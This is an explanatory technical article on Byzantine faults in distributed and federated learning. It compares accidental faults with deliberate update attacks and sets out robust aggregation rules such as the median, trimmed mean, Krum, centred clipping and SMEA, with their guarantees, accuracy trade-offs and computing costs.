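# Byzantine failures in distributed learning: faulty sensors, noisy links and deliberate attacks

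## Faults, attacks and the word "Byzantine" in distributed training

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, computes a change to the model from its own share of the data, and a central server combines the changes. In federated learning, the data also stay on phones or inside hospitals and banks, and the workers, usually called clients, send only the computed changes to the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and the classifier behind Apple's "Hey Siri" among the products that use it.

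Some of the changes that reach the server are wrong because a sensor drifts, a user taps the wrong button, a processor miscalculates, a radio link flips a few bits, or somebody tampers with a worker to damage the model. Computer scientists call all of these "Byzantine", and many of their defences assume the worst case, a well-informed attacker. Researchers disagree about whether accidental faults, such as a broken thermometer, call for the same defence.

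### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that form a vector $w$. The loss measures the model's mistakes on the data, and training searches for parameters that make it small. The gradient of the loss is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round has four steps:

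1. Broadcast: the server picks a set of workers and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Local computation: each worker $k$ starts from $w_t$ and takes one or more gradient steps on its own data, ending with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. Upload: each worker sends its result to the server.
4. Averaging: the server takes a weighted average of the results, which becomes the new model.

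When all $n$ workers take part, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{m_k}{m}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of training examples on worker $k$ and $m$ is the total over all workers. A worker with twice the data has twice the weight. Since the weights add up to one, the same rule also reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{m_k}{m}\, u_k, \qquad u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

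and $u_k$ is the worker's update. If every worker takes a single step over all its local data, the average is exactly the step that gradient descent would take on the pooled data. With several local steps this equality no longer holds, but the server needs fewer rounds of communication.

The common starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either original model when both had started from the same random parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different ones.

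According to Avent and colleagues, a typical round of training on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. They expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out. The original algorithm has no protection against bad updates, because McMahan and colleagues worked in a controlled setting and did not address clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates".

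Suppose, for example, that five workers hold equal amounts of data and the model has a single parameter. Four of them send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose average is 1.05. The fifth has a fault and always sends 100. The server averages all five and gets (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 100) / 5 = 20.84, about twenty times the average of the other four.

An attacker can do more harm than a stuck machine because it can choose the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one worker can make any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, including an average, equal any vector $U$. For an average of $n$ updates, it sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other workers' updates. To turn the step in the example into −1, the fifth worker sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2. This value is far less conspicuous than 100, and it makes the model move backwards.

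Adding workers reduces the effect of the stuck machine. If 999 honest workers average 1.05 and one sends 100, the overall average is about 1.15. But an attacker can still bring the average to −1 by sending −2,048.95. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, which is 1.1 for the five updates with the stuck machine.

### Where the word comes from

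The term is older than federated learning and comes from work on faulty computers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wanted to build reliable computers out of unreliable parts. The usual method was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Voting works only if all the working processors start from the same input. A faulty input unit can prevent that, for example by putting a marginal voltage on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working clock can give two processors different values if they read it while it is advancing.

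They described the problem as a story in which a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of the officers, perhaps including the commander, are traitors and may send anything. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. With three officers, one of them a traitor, this is impossible. If Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander but hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat", either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. In general, when officers can alter what they pass on, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. With signatures that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

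The generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) were originally Albanian. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and that he then thought of "Byzantine" as the obvious replacement. Lamport and his two coauthors had published the core result two years earlier, and he gives the new name as the main reason for writing the 1982 paper.

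In this story, "traitor" means a malfunctioning component and "loyal" means a working one. Lamport and colleagues do consider sabotage when they discuss signatures, where they distinguish "random malfunction" from "malicious intelligence" because the two require different signatures. Against random malfunction, it is enough to multiply each message by a secret odd number, modulo some large $P$; a processor without the secret then produces a valid signature with probability $1/P$. If a human is trying to disrupt the system, designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem. So even in the founding paper, knowing that a fault was accidental allowed a simpler defence.

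Older, milder fault models limit how a component may fail. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) compares them. In a crash, the component loses its internal state. In an omission fault, it does not respond to some inputs. In a timing fault, it responds too early or too late. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour, which includes all the others.

In distributed training, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one. If the fifth worker in the example crashes, the server can average the other four updates and get 1.05, the right answer. If the server counts the missing update as zero, as Blanchard and colleagues do, it gets 0.84, a shorter step in the right direction. When the fifth worker sends a wrong value instead, the average is 20.84. Engineers therefore like to assume, as Lamport and colleagues observed, that a computer "may fail to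 respond but will never respond incorrectly". Lamport's group thought this assumption unsafe where a system needs extremely high reliability.

### A strict sense and a loose one

In the strict sense, a Byzantine fault is one that looks different to different observers, like the marginal voltage on the wire. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) use a version of this definition in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, a survey of networks of robots, vehicles and drones. They call an attack Byzantine if the attacker can send different false values to different neighbours, and malicious if all neighbours get the same false value. On that definition, a worker that reports to a single server cannot be Byzantine, since there is only one observer. They add that the terms vary from field to field.

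Machine learning mostly uses the loose sense, in which a Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector. This is a different problem from the one addressed by the 1982 algorithms, which make all processors use the same input but do not correct an input that is wrong for all of them. For that, Lamport and colleagues recommended redundant devices, such as several radars instead of one. In training with a trusted server, agreement is automatic, so the remaining problem is dealing with wrong values.

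The loose definition covers what a worker sends but not why, so papers list different causes. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) names crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels, and adds that such machines may also be open to coordinated attack. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects, lost messages, hacked machines and maliciously labelled data. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing defences, lists hardware or software failures, corrupted local data and malicious intent.

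Other papers emphasize intent. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) starts from Byzantine attacks and treats malfunctioning nodes as a case the attack model already includes. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026), a survey in information theory, describes Byzantine users as users who may intentionally manipulate updates or falsify sensor measurements.

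Papers also disagree about how much a Byzantine worker knows. Blanchard and colleagues let it see every other worker's update before it picks its own. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models* (2024) allows arbitrary corrupted values but requires them to be independent of the values they replace, and it treats an adversary who sees those values first as a separate, stronger model. A stuck sensor fits the weaker model, but the calculation that produced −9.2 requires the stronger one.

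Below, "Byzantine worker" has the loose sense: a worker that may send anything, whatever the cause.

### Following a wrong update to its source

Accidental faults can occur at each of the three stages an update passes through. A data fault occurs when data is measured or labeled, with causes such as a fogged camera, a thermometer that reads two degrees high, or a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". The worker then computes correctly on bad data. A computation fault occurs in the hardware or software that turns data into an update. A link fault occurs between worker and server, as noise, flipped bits or lost packets.

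An attack can enter at the same three places. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the worker then follows the protocol as usual. An attacker who controls the worker can skip the training and write the update directly, and one on the network can alter the update in transit. Whether attackers can do less harm when they can only alter the data is a separate question that needs its own mathematical analysis.

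Avent and colleagues sort accidents differently, into three non-malicious failure modes.

*Client reporting failures* occur when a device drops out or responds too late. Plain federated averaging can handle them without significant changes, since the server averages the updates it receives and can select extra devices to compensate for missing ones. Dropouts cause more trouble under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update, because a device may drop out partway through the protocol.

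*Data pipeline failures* are bugs in the code that turns raw user data into training examples. A bug might invert the pixels of every image or run words together. In federated learning the server has no access to the data, so an engineer can't find the problem by inspecting them, as they could in a data centre. Such a bug is a software error, but it acts like a data fault because the training step runs correctly on bad input.

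*Noisy model updates* are updates that the network or the system's architecture has distorted, or that come from noisy data. Examples of noisy data are upscaled pictures from a low-resolution camera and a recommendation that a user marked as irrelevant by accident.

This scheme groups failures by what an operator has to deal with, so one group can contain failures from different sources. Noisy updates, for example, include both data faults and link faults. The scheme has no separate group for a chip that silently multiplies incorrectly, although this may well be the hardest accident to notice.

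The same paper described non-malicious failures as generally less damaging than attacks and potentially more common. It called noisy updates "mild forms" of poisoning and suggested that defences against poisoning should therefore work on them. But it questioned whether this was practical, because demonstrably robust training methods were lacking and because of the computation required. It also suggested that plain averaging might tolerate small amounts of noise without such defences. Much of the later disagreement over accidental faults starts from these two suggestions.

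### What separates accidents from attacks

Five properties matter to a defence, and accidents and attacks differ on them to varying degrees.

| Property | Accidental fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to other workers' updates | No | Often, if the attacker can see or estimate them |
| Senders collude | No, but a shared cause can produce similar errors | Possible |
| Size of the error | Bounded for most sensors and labels; practically unbounded for some flipped bits | Whatever the attacker picks, often small enough to blend in |
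| Direction of the error | None for random noise; steady for miscalibration and systematic mislabelling | Usually steady, towards the attacker's aim |
| Workers affected | Anything from one to all | Those the attacker controls |

Attacks differ from faults most clearly in that they can adapt. A broken sensor produces the same readings whatever the other workers send. The optimised attacks in González and colleagues' library take the honest updates as input, try a range of attack strengths, and keep the one that moves the server's result farthest from the honest average. Real attackers may be less able to adapt. Avent and colleagues point out that when a server samples a few thousand phones out of hundreds of millions, it is unlikely to pick the same phone twice, so the owner of a single phone would probably get no second round in which to adapt.

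Collusion can defeat rules that survive any single fault. Suppose that instead of averaging, the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, which is always the one nearest the average. With one worker stuck at 100, the average is 20.84 and the server picks the nearest update, 1.2, which is an honest value. If a sixth worker then joins and sends 20.84, the average stays the same and the server picks that worker's update. Blanchard and colleagues used this construction to show that the rule fails against two cooperating workers. Two independent faults would hardly ever combine this way, but accidental faults can still resemble each other when they have a common cause, such as a bad batch of sensors or a bug in one release of an app.

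The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it was deliberate. Many data faults are bounded, because a thermometer has a limited range and a mislabelled image can only carry one of the existing labels, although a large input can still produce a large gradient. Corrupted numbers have no useful bound. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A careful attacker may stay close to the honest updates in magnitude and variance to avoid detection, so the most extreme value in a round may well not be malicious.

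Errors cancel in an average only if they point in different directions. If every worker's update carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the noise in an equal-weight average of $n$ updates has variance σ²/$n$, and errors from different rounds partly cancel as well. A constant error does not shrink in this way. If all the thermometers read two degrees high, so does their average, however many rounds there are. In this respect, a miscalibrated sensor is more like an attack than like radio noise.

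The number of affected workers matters because robust rules rely on a sound majority. An attacker has to gain control of machines, and the usual analysis caps their number at some $f$ well below $n$. Accidental faults are not limited in this way. Receiver noise affects every update that arrives over a wireless link, and a preprocessing bug affects every phone with the faulty release. In those cases the server has no group of clean updates to rely on, even if each error is mild.

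## The view that every faulty worker should be treated as an attacker

When one worker sends 0.6 and the others send values around 1, the server cannot tell from the number alone why it differs. Much of the field concludes that the server should treat up to $f$ workers as attackers rather than look for the cause, and should combine the updates with a rule whose result stays acceptable whatever those workers send.

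The argument for treating every faulty worker as an attacker is that a guarantee that holds for every vector a worker could send also holds for the vector that a cracked lens or a flipped bit produces. Designers don't have to list the ways sensors, chips and radio links can fail, and the guarantee extends to failures nobody foresaw. A defence built for one kind of fault offers no such guarantee against others. For example, a filter designed for random receiver noise does nothing about a few phones whose software inverts every image.

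Accidents were part of the motivation from the start. Blanchard and colleagues argued that spreading a computation over more machines raises the risk of crashes and computation errors. They named stalled processes and "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" as practical causes of completely arbitrary behaviour. Dong Yin, Yudong Chen and colleagues also had faulty hardware and unreliable channels in mind. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, they justified the Byzantine model on the grounds that the resulting behaviour is unpredictable. Rachid Guerraoui, a co-author of Blanchard's paper, has kept to this position. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues list hardware and software bugs, data corruption and network latency alongside malicious adversaries, and assume adversarial machines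 "to cover all such possible scenarios".

The guarantee holds only while no more than $f$ workers are faulty, so it does not cover a bug that affects every phone. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that the server knows $f$ and suggests that an operator can estimate it from statistics on past system failures. The operator would then plan as if each of those failures were an attack.

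### How each rule works

Each rule takes the $n$ updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and returns a single vector. Every update is a list of $d$ numbers, one per model parameter.

The server computes the coordinate-wise median one parameter at a time. For each parameter, it sorts the $n$ values it has received and keeps the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even. The result can combine values from many workers, so it may not equal any single worker's update.

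The coordinate-wise trimmed mean starts from the same sorted lists. The server deletes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n-2f$. This uses more of the honest data than the median does, but someone has to choose how many values to delete. Suppose two of five workers are stuck at 100, the other three send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the server deletes one value at each end. One of the 100s remains, and the result is (1.0 + 1.1 + 100) / 3, or about 34. With very few workers, the two rules can give the same result. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses four clients, where deleting one value at each end leaves the middle two, whose mean is the median.

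The geometric median treats each update as a point in $d$-dimensional space and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - u_i \rVert$$

If the distances were squared, the answer would be the plain average. Without the square, an update a thousand times farther away has no more pull on the result than a near one, which makes the rule robust. No formula gives the point directly, so the server approaches it by averaging the updates repeatedly, giving distant ones less weight. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the server first splits the workers into batches and averages within each batch, then takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Each faulty worker can spoil one batch, so the server needs more than $2f$ batches.

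Krum, which has its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, returns one worker's update unchanged. It has three steps:

1. For each worker, the server computes the squared distance from its update to every other update.
2. It adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the worker's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. If two workers tie, the one with the lower number wins.

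The score leaves out the most distant updates, so one colluding worker can no longer pull the centre towards another. A common extension, MultiKrum, averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

Krum's original proof requires $2f+2 < n$. With four workers and $f=1$, each worker still has one neighbour, so the server can compute the scores, but the proof no longer applies. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule to tolerate any $f$ below $n/2$. The original proof also requires accurate gradients. For 25 workers and $f=5$, the formula from Blanchard's group requires the typical error of one honest gradient to stay below about one-eleventh of the true gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so workers need ever larger batches of data to keep meeting this condition.

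In centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, the server starts from a guess $c$, normally the result of the previous round. It subtracts $c$ from every update, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ without changing its direction, averages the differences, and adds the average to $c$:

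$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - c)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - c\rVert}\right)$$

No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, whatever it sends. The server may repeat the procedure from the new centre, but Karimireddy's group found that one pass was often enough.

Allouah and Guerraoui's group proposed smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA, in the trilemma paper. The server goes through every set of $n-f$ workers. For each set, it finds the direction in which the updates vary most and measures the variance along it, which is the largest eigenvalue of the set's covariance matrix. It then averages the updates in the set with the smallest such eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue can reveal a coordinated push along one direction that would go unnoticed in the total variance, which sums the variance over all $d$ directions.

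### A stuck sensor and a drifting one

Of the five workers in the earlier example, the four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The server allows for one fault. The fifth worker is either stuck at 100 or has a drifting sensor that lowers its update to 0.6.

| Rule | Fifth worker sends 100 | Fifth worker sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.84 | 0.96 |
| Median (also the geometric median) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
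| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MultiKrum, $m=4$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Centred clipping, $c=1$, $\tau=0.5$ | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| SMEA | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, and SMEA picks the four values with the smallest variance. Krum produces a tie in both rounds, because the updates 1.0 and 1.1 each have two neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and therefore both score 0.02. The server breaks the tie by taking the lower-numbered worker.

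Every robust rule gives a usable step against the stuck sensor. The drifting sensor is subtler, since its value lies 0.3 below the lowest honest one and the honest values span 0.3. The plain average is off by only 0.09 and the median by 0.05. Centred clipping with this radius clips nothing, so it returns the plain average.

MultiKrum and SMEA leave out 0.6 and recover 1.05 exactly, but they leave out one worker in every round, whether or not anything is wrong, so the exclusion is not evidence of a fault. The fifth worker might have a working thermometer in a colder place. The right answer would then be the plain average, 0.96, and MultiKrum and SMEA would be off by 0.09 because they had discarded the only data from that place. None of these rules identifies the drifting sensor as broken. They are designed to limit the damage that any $f$ workers can do, which also reduces the influence of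 a worker with unusual data.

### What the guarantee promises

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put this purpose into a definition that covers most of the rules. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2$$

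where $\bar{u}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. In words: choose any $n-f$ workers and suppose that they are the honest ones. The squared distance between the rule's output and their average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of their updates. The condition has to hold for every choice of $S$ because the server does not know which workers are honest. The other $f$ updates do not appear on the right-hand side, so a faulty worker cannot loosen the bound by sending larger numbers.

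In the round with the stuck sensor, the median differed from the honest average by 0.05, which is 0.0025 when squared. Dividing this by the honest variance of 0.0125 gives a ratio of 0.2. The coefficient $\kappa$ must be at least the largest such ratio over all possible rounds.

A case with four workers shows why $f$ must stay below $n/2$. Suppose up to two of them may be faulty, and two send 0 while the other two send 1. If the two that sent 0 are honest, their values have zero variance, so the definition requires the rule to return exactly 0. If the two that sent 1 are honest, the rule must return exactly 1. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so no rule can meet both requirements. The same argument works whenever half or more of the workers may be faulty.

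Below that limit some error is still unavoidable. Suppose that four of five workers send 0, one sends 1, and $f=1$. The four may be the honest ones, so the rule has to return 0. But the fifth worker may also be honest and one of the four faulty. In that case the honest average is 1/4, the squared error is 1/16, the honest variance is 3/16, and the ratio is 1/3. With $n-f$ workers at 0 and $f$ at 1, the same calculation gives

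$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

for every rule. The bound is small when faults are rare and grows steeply near one-half: with 25 workers it is 1/3 for $f=5$ and 12 for $f=12$.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and tightened the known bounds for Krum. Their formulas and those of Allouah's two papers give the following guaranteed values of $\kappa$, where $r = f/(n-2f)$:

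| Rule | Guaranteed $\kappa$ | $n=100$, $f=1$ | $n=25$, $f=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| SMEA | $\frac{4f}{n-f}(1+r)^2$ | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum, $m=n-f$ | $(1+r)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2f}{n-f}}+\tfrac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.1 | 7.1 |
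| Krum | $(1+\sqrt{2})^2(1+r)$ | 5.9 | 7.8 |

These are upper bounds, and a rule may do better. For MultiKrum with 25 workers and $f=5$, Bareilles and colleagues place the true value between 1.3 and 4.4. Centred clipping has a similar guarantee, in which the error grows with the share of faulty workers and the variance of the honest ones. But the proof covers at most 10% faulty workers and has an unoptimized constant of 4,000.

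With one fault among 100 workers, the trimmed mean and SMEA come close to the honest workers' average. The medians and Krum do not, no matter how rare faults are. For example, if half of the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, their average is 0, but one faulty worker sending +1 makes the median and Krum return +1.

Assuming a high number of faulty workers to be safe also weakens the guarantee in the ordinary case, when few are faulty. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds Krum's coefficient by $6(n-f)/(n-f-\hat f)$, where $f$ is the true number of faulty workers and $\hat f$ is the server's guess. With 25 workers and one real fault, the bound is 6.3 if the server guesses one and 11.1 if it guesses eleven.

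### Honest workers who differ

The right-hand side of the definition contains the honest workers' variance, so the guarantee gets weaker as their data become more varied. Let $G^2$ be the largest value that the variance of the honest workers' gradients reaches during training. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule finds a model $\hat w$ with

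$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat w) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest workers, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $C$ depends on the starting point and on how smooth the loss is. More rounds shrink the last term. The term $4\kappa G^2$ stays however long training runs. If all honest workers have the same gradient, $G$ is zero and the error disappears in the long run.

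Earlier work had shown that with $f$ faulty workers, no algorithm can reduce the remaining error below the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$, where $G$ is the typical disagreement among honest workers' gradients. This is because the server cannot tell a wrong gradient from a correct one computed on unusual data. The upper bound is also loose in practice. For the trimmed mean with 25 workers and $f=5$, it allows a final gradient about 3.3 times as long as $G$.

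Rules designed to resist attackers can reduce accuracy even when no worker is faulty. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 honest workers with different data. Each successive digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, because the model learned the two or three most common digits and neglected the rest. When the workers had similarly distributed data, all the rules reached between 97.7% and 98.8%.

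An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything abnormal. In the same paper's "mimic" attack, 5 of 25 workers copy the updates of one honest worker, so that worker's data count several times. When the workers' data differed, accuracy under this attack fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median, but was 92.7% with plain averaging.

Even when workers are identical, the median of their gradients can differ from the average if the gradients follow a skewed distribution. In "Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization", Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of the density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, a gap that remains with any number of workers. They advise caution with medians and Krum where small batches or rare categories skew the gradients, as in language tasks. They consider these rules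 adequate for standard image recognition with large batches.

### How much accuracy the protection costs

A server that always returns zero is immune to faulty workers but learns nothing, as Yin's group pointed out. They therefore asked how close a robust algorithm can get to the best possible model with a limited amount of data. In their setting $n$ workers each hold $s$ examples drawn from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha = f/n$ of the workers is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, no algorithm can bring the error in the parameters below the order of

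$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the usual sampling error for $ns$ examples. The first is the bias that faulty workers can introduce. It depends on $s$ because each honest worker's gradient has an error of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, and a faulty worker can hide within that range.

The trimmed mean attains this rate. The median has an additional term of order $1/s$:

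$$\text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} \qquad\qquad \text{median: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{1}{s}$$

If constants are ignored, the two terms of the optimal rate are equal when $f = \sqrt{n}$. With 100 workers, ten faulty ones roughly double the error, and a single faulty one increases it by about a tenth. The median's extra term matters when there are more workers than examples per worker, as can happen with phones. For 5,000 phones with 50 examples each, the sampling error is about 0.002 and the extra term is 0.02.

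This is probably the most encouraging result for the view that every fault should get worst-case treatment. When workers have similar data and faults are rare, the trimmed mean adds little error, and no other method could improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The method of Chen and colleagues, which takes the geometric median of batch averages, has an error rate worse by up to a factor of $\sqrt{f}$. Both results assume identically distributed data, so neither carries over directly to hospitals or phones whose data differ.

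### Two repairs: momentum and mixing

Apart from centred clipping, the rules described so far use only the current round's gradients. An attacker can therefore add a small error in the same direction every round. If the error is smaller than the random variation between honest gradients, it can't be detected in any single round, but over hundreds of rounds it moves the model a long way. Karimireddy's group proved that any algorithm that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds can be defeated by such an attack. For strongly convex problems with curvature $\mu$, an error of order $\alpha\sigma^2/\mu$ remains, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest worker's gradient. A drifting sensor produces much the same steady error without an attacker.

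Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each worker sends a running average:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,p_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Workers usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of their data. The resulting sampling noise is independent from round to round, so averaging cuts its variance to around a tenth. A steady error stays at full size and becomes easier to distinguish from the noise. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 25 workers of which 5 or 11 were hostile, momentum generally improved every rule. Momentum does not reduce the differences that come from the workers' own data, because those are steady too.

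The proof assumes that the same workers are faulty throughout. If an adversary can take over a different group each round, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Accidental faults often move between workers too, and momentum prolongs their effect. If one bit flip during the gradient computation produces a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸, a worker with $\beta = 0.9$ adds a tenth of it to its running average. That error shrinks by 10% per round and takes more than 800 rounds to fall below 1. Unless the worker resets its average, a momentary fault therefore makes it count as one of the $f$ faulty workers for a large part of the training run.

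Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, addresses the differences between workers. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with the drifting sensor, the updates 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 each become 1.05, and 0.6 becomes 0.9. The update 0.9 becomes either 0.9 or 1.05, because 0.6 and 1.2 are equally far from it. In both cases the median is 1.05, compared with 1.0 without mixing.

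If the rule had coefficient $\kappa$ before, the combination has at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

For the median with one fault among 100 workers, this lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 4.1 to 0.4. With 5 faults among 25 workers, the coefficient becomes 16, worse than the 7.1 for the median alone, so the improvement is proven only when faults are fairly rare.

Experiments show a benefit well beyond that range. Allouah's group trained a digit classifier on 17 workers, 4 of them hostile, with extremely uneven data and under five attacks. All runs used worker momentum. The table compares mixing with bucketing, an earlier method from Karimireddy's group, by their lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

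| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Guessing among ten digits gives 10%. Without faulty workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates at random, averages them in groups of $b$ and applies the robust rule to the group averages. This divides the variance of the honest inputs by $b$, but one faulty worker corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can also rise by a factor of $b$. Nearest-neighbour mixing does not use random groups. It reduces the variance of the honest inputs to the order of $f/n$ of its former value and limits how far their average moves.

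The software library of González and colleagues offers both methods as steps before aggregation, along with two kinds of clipping. Its benchmark records the best accuracy a rule reaches under each attack and reports the lowest. In a demonstration with ten honest and two hostile workers, the trimmed mean stayed accurate under one optimised attack but lost accuracy under two others, even when clipping and mixing were applied first. This is consistent with the argument for planning for the worst case, although the benchmark can find only the worst of the attacks that someone has programmed.

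### Computing cost

Robust rules also take more computation than an average, which needs about $nd$ operations. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues list operation counts of order $dn$ for the coordinate-wise median, $dn\log n$ for the trimmed mean, $dn + d/\varepsilon^2$ for a geometric median of accuracy $\varepsilon$, and $dn^2$ for Krum, MultiKrum and nearest-neighbour mixing. The computation for centred clipping grows linearly with $n$. The $n^2$ term comes from comparing every pair of updates across $d$ coordinates. A hundred workers form 4,950 pairs, and 5,000 phones form about 12.5 million.

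For modest numbers of workers, measured times are low and do not follow this order. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a more elaborate relative of Krum, reports a mean of about 7.1 milliseconds per round for Krum on its test hardware. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians took significantly longer, although theory ranks them as faster. This is probably because the theoretical formulas leave out constant factors, and the $n^2$ term adds little time when $n$ is small. The paper's new rule was the slowest, but the paper still considers its running time practical for a server. In most systems, a few milliseconds are minor compared with the time workers need to compute and send their updates.

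SMEA has the strongest guarantee in the table of coefficients, but hardly anybody can run it at scale. It has to examine every set of $n-f$ workers, which means 53,130 sets for 25 workers with $f=5$ and about 17 trillion for 100 workers with $f=10$. For each set, the standard method of finding the largest eigenvalue takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) credits SMEA with the lowest known error among robust rules when workers add noise to their updates to protect privacy, but calls the computation prohibitive in practice.

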